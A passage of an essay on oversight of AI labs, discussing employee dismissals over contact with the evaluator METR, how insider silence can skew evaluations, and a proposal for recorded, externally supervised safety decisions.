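Both sides could be describing the same conversations. An evaluator is most useful when it learns things that a company considers sensitive, so an employee could do the job well and break a rule at the same time. It would help to know what the rule said, whether the researchers had been told beforehand how it applied to METR, and whether OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for giving METR equally sensitive information that made the company look good.

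Whoever is right, the dismissals make METR's work at OpenAI harder to interpret. Employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that, by one account, was about talking to an evaluator. If they say less to evaluators as a result, a review may come out more favourable than it should, even if the evaluator has excellent formal access.

People who speak publicly are a small and unrepresentative sample of a lab's staff. Employees who think the company is careful have no reason to resign in protest, and few reporters would write about them. Worried employees may keep quiet to protect their careers or the value of their shares, especially just before the company goes public. The first effect makes concern look more common than it is and the second makes it look less common, so the number of resignations doesn't give even a rough estimate of how many employees are alarmed.

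Some of these accounts still deserve more weight than others. Coxon had worked at two of the labs and could compare them. Hubinger stayed at his lab, so he had no departure to justify, and his warning could embarrass an employer he depended on. But both offered judgements about the future, which outsiders can't check. Outsiders could more easily check an insider's report that a lab skipped a particular test on a particular date.

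Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a way to depend less on the few insiders who speak out. Before every consequential decision, a lab would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary that named the person responsible but not the objectors, so that a junior employee could object without being punished. The review they propose would judge whether the lab disclosed the evidence and answered any warning in writing, regardless of how the decision turned out.

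They also want labs to publish how many decisions changed after somebody objected, which they consider more revealing than how many projects were stopped. A lab could inflate the number of changed decisions by recording trivial objections, so the supervisor would have to check what the objections were about. But the number would measure something that frameworks and risk reports leave out. The safety index suggests that some labs would struggle even to name who can block a decision. Its panel advised OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule their own safety advisers, and couldn't establish which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent.
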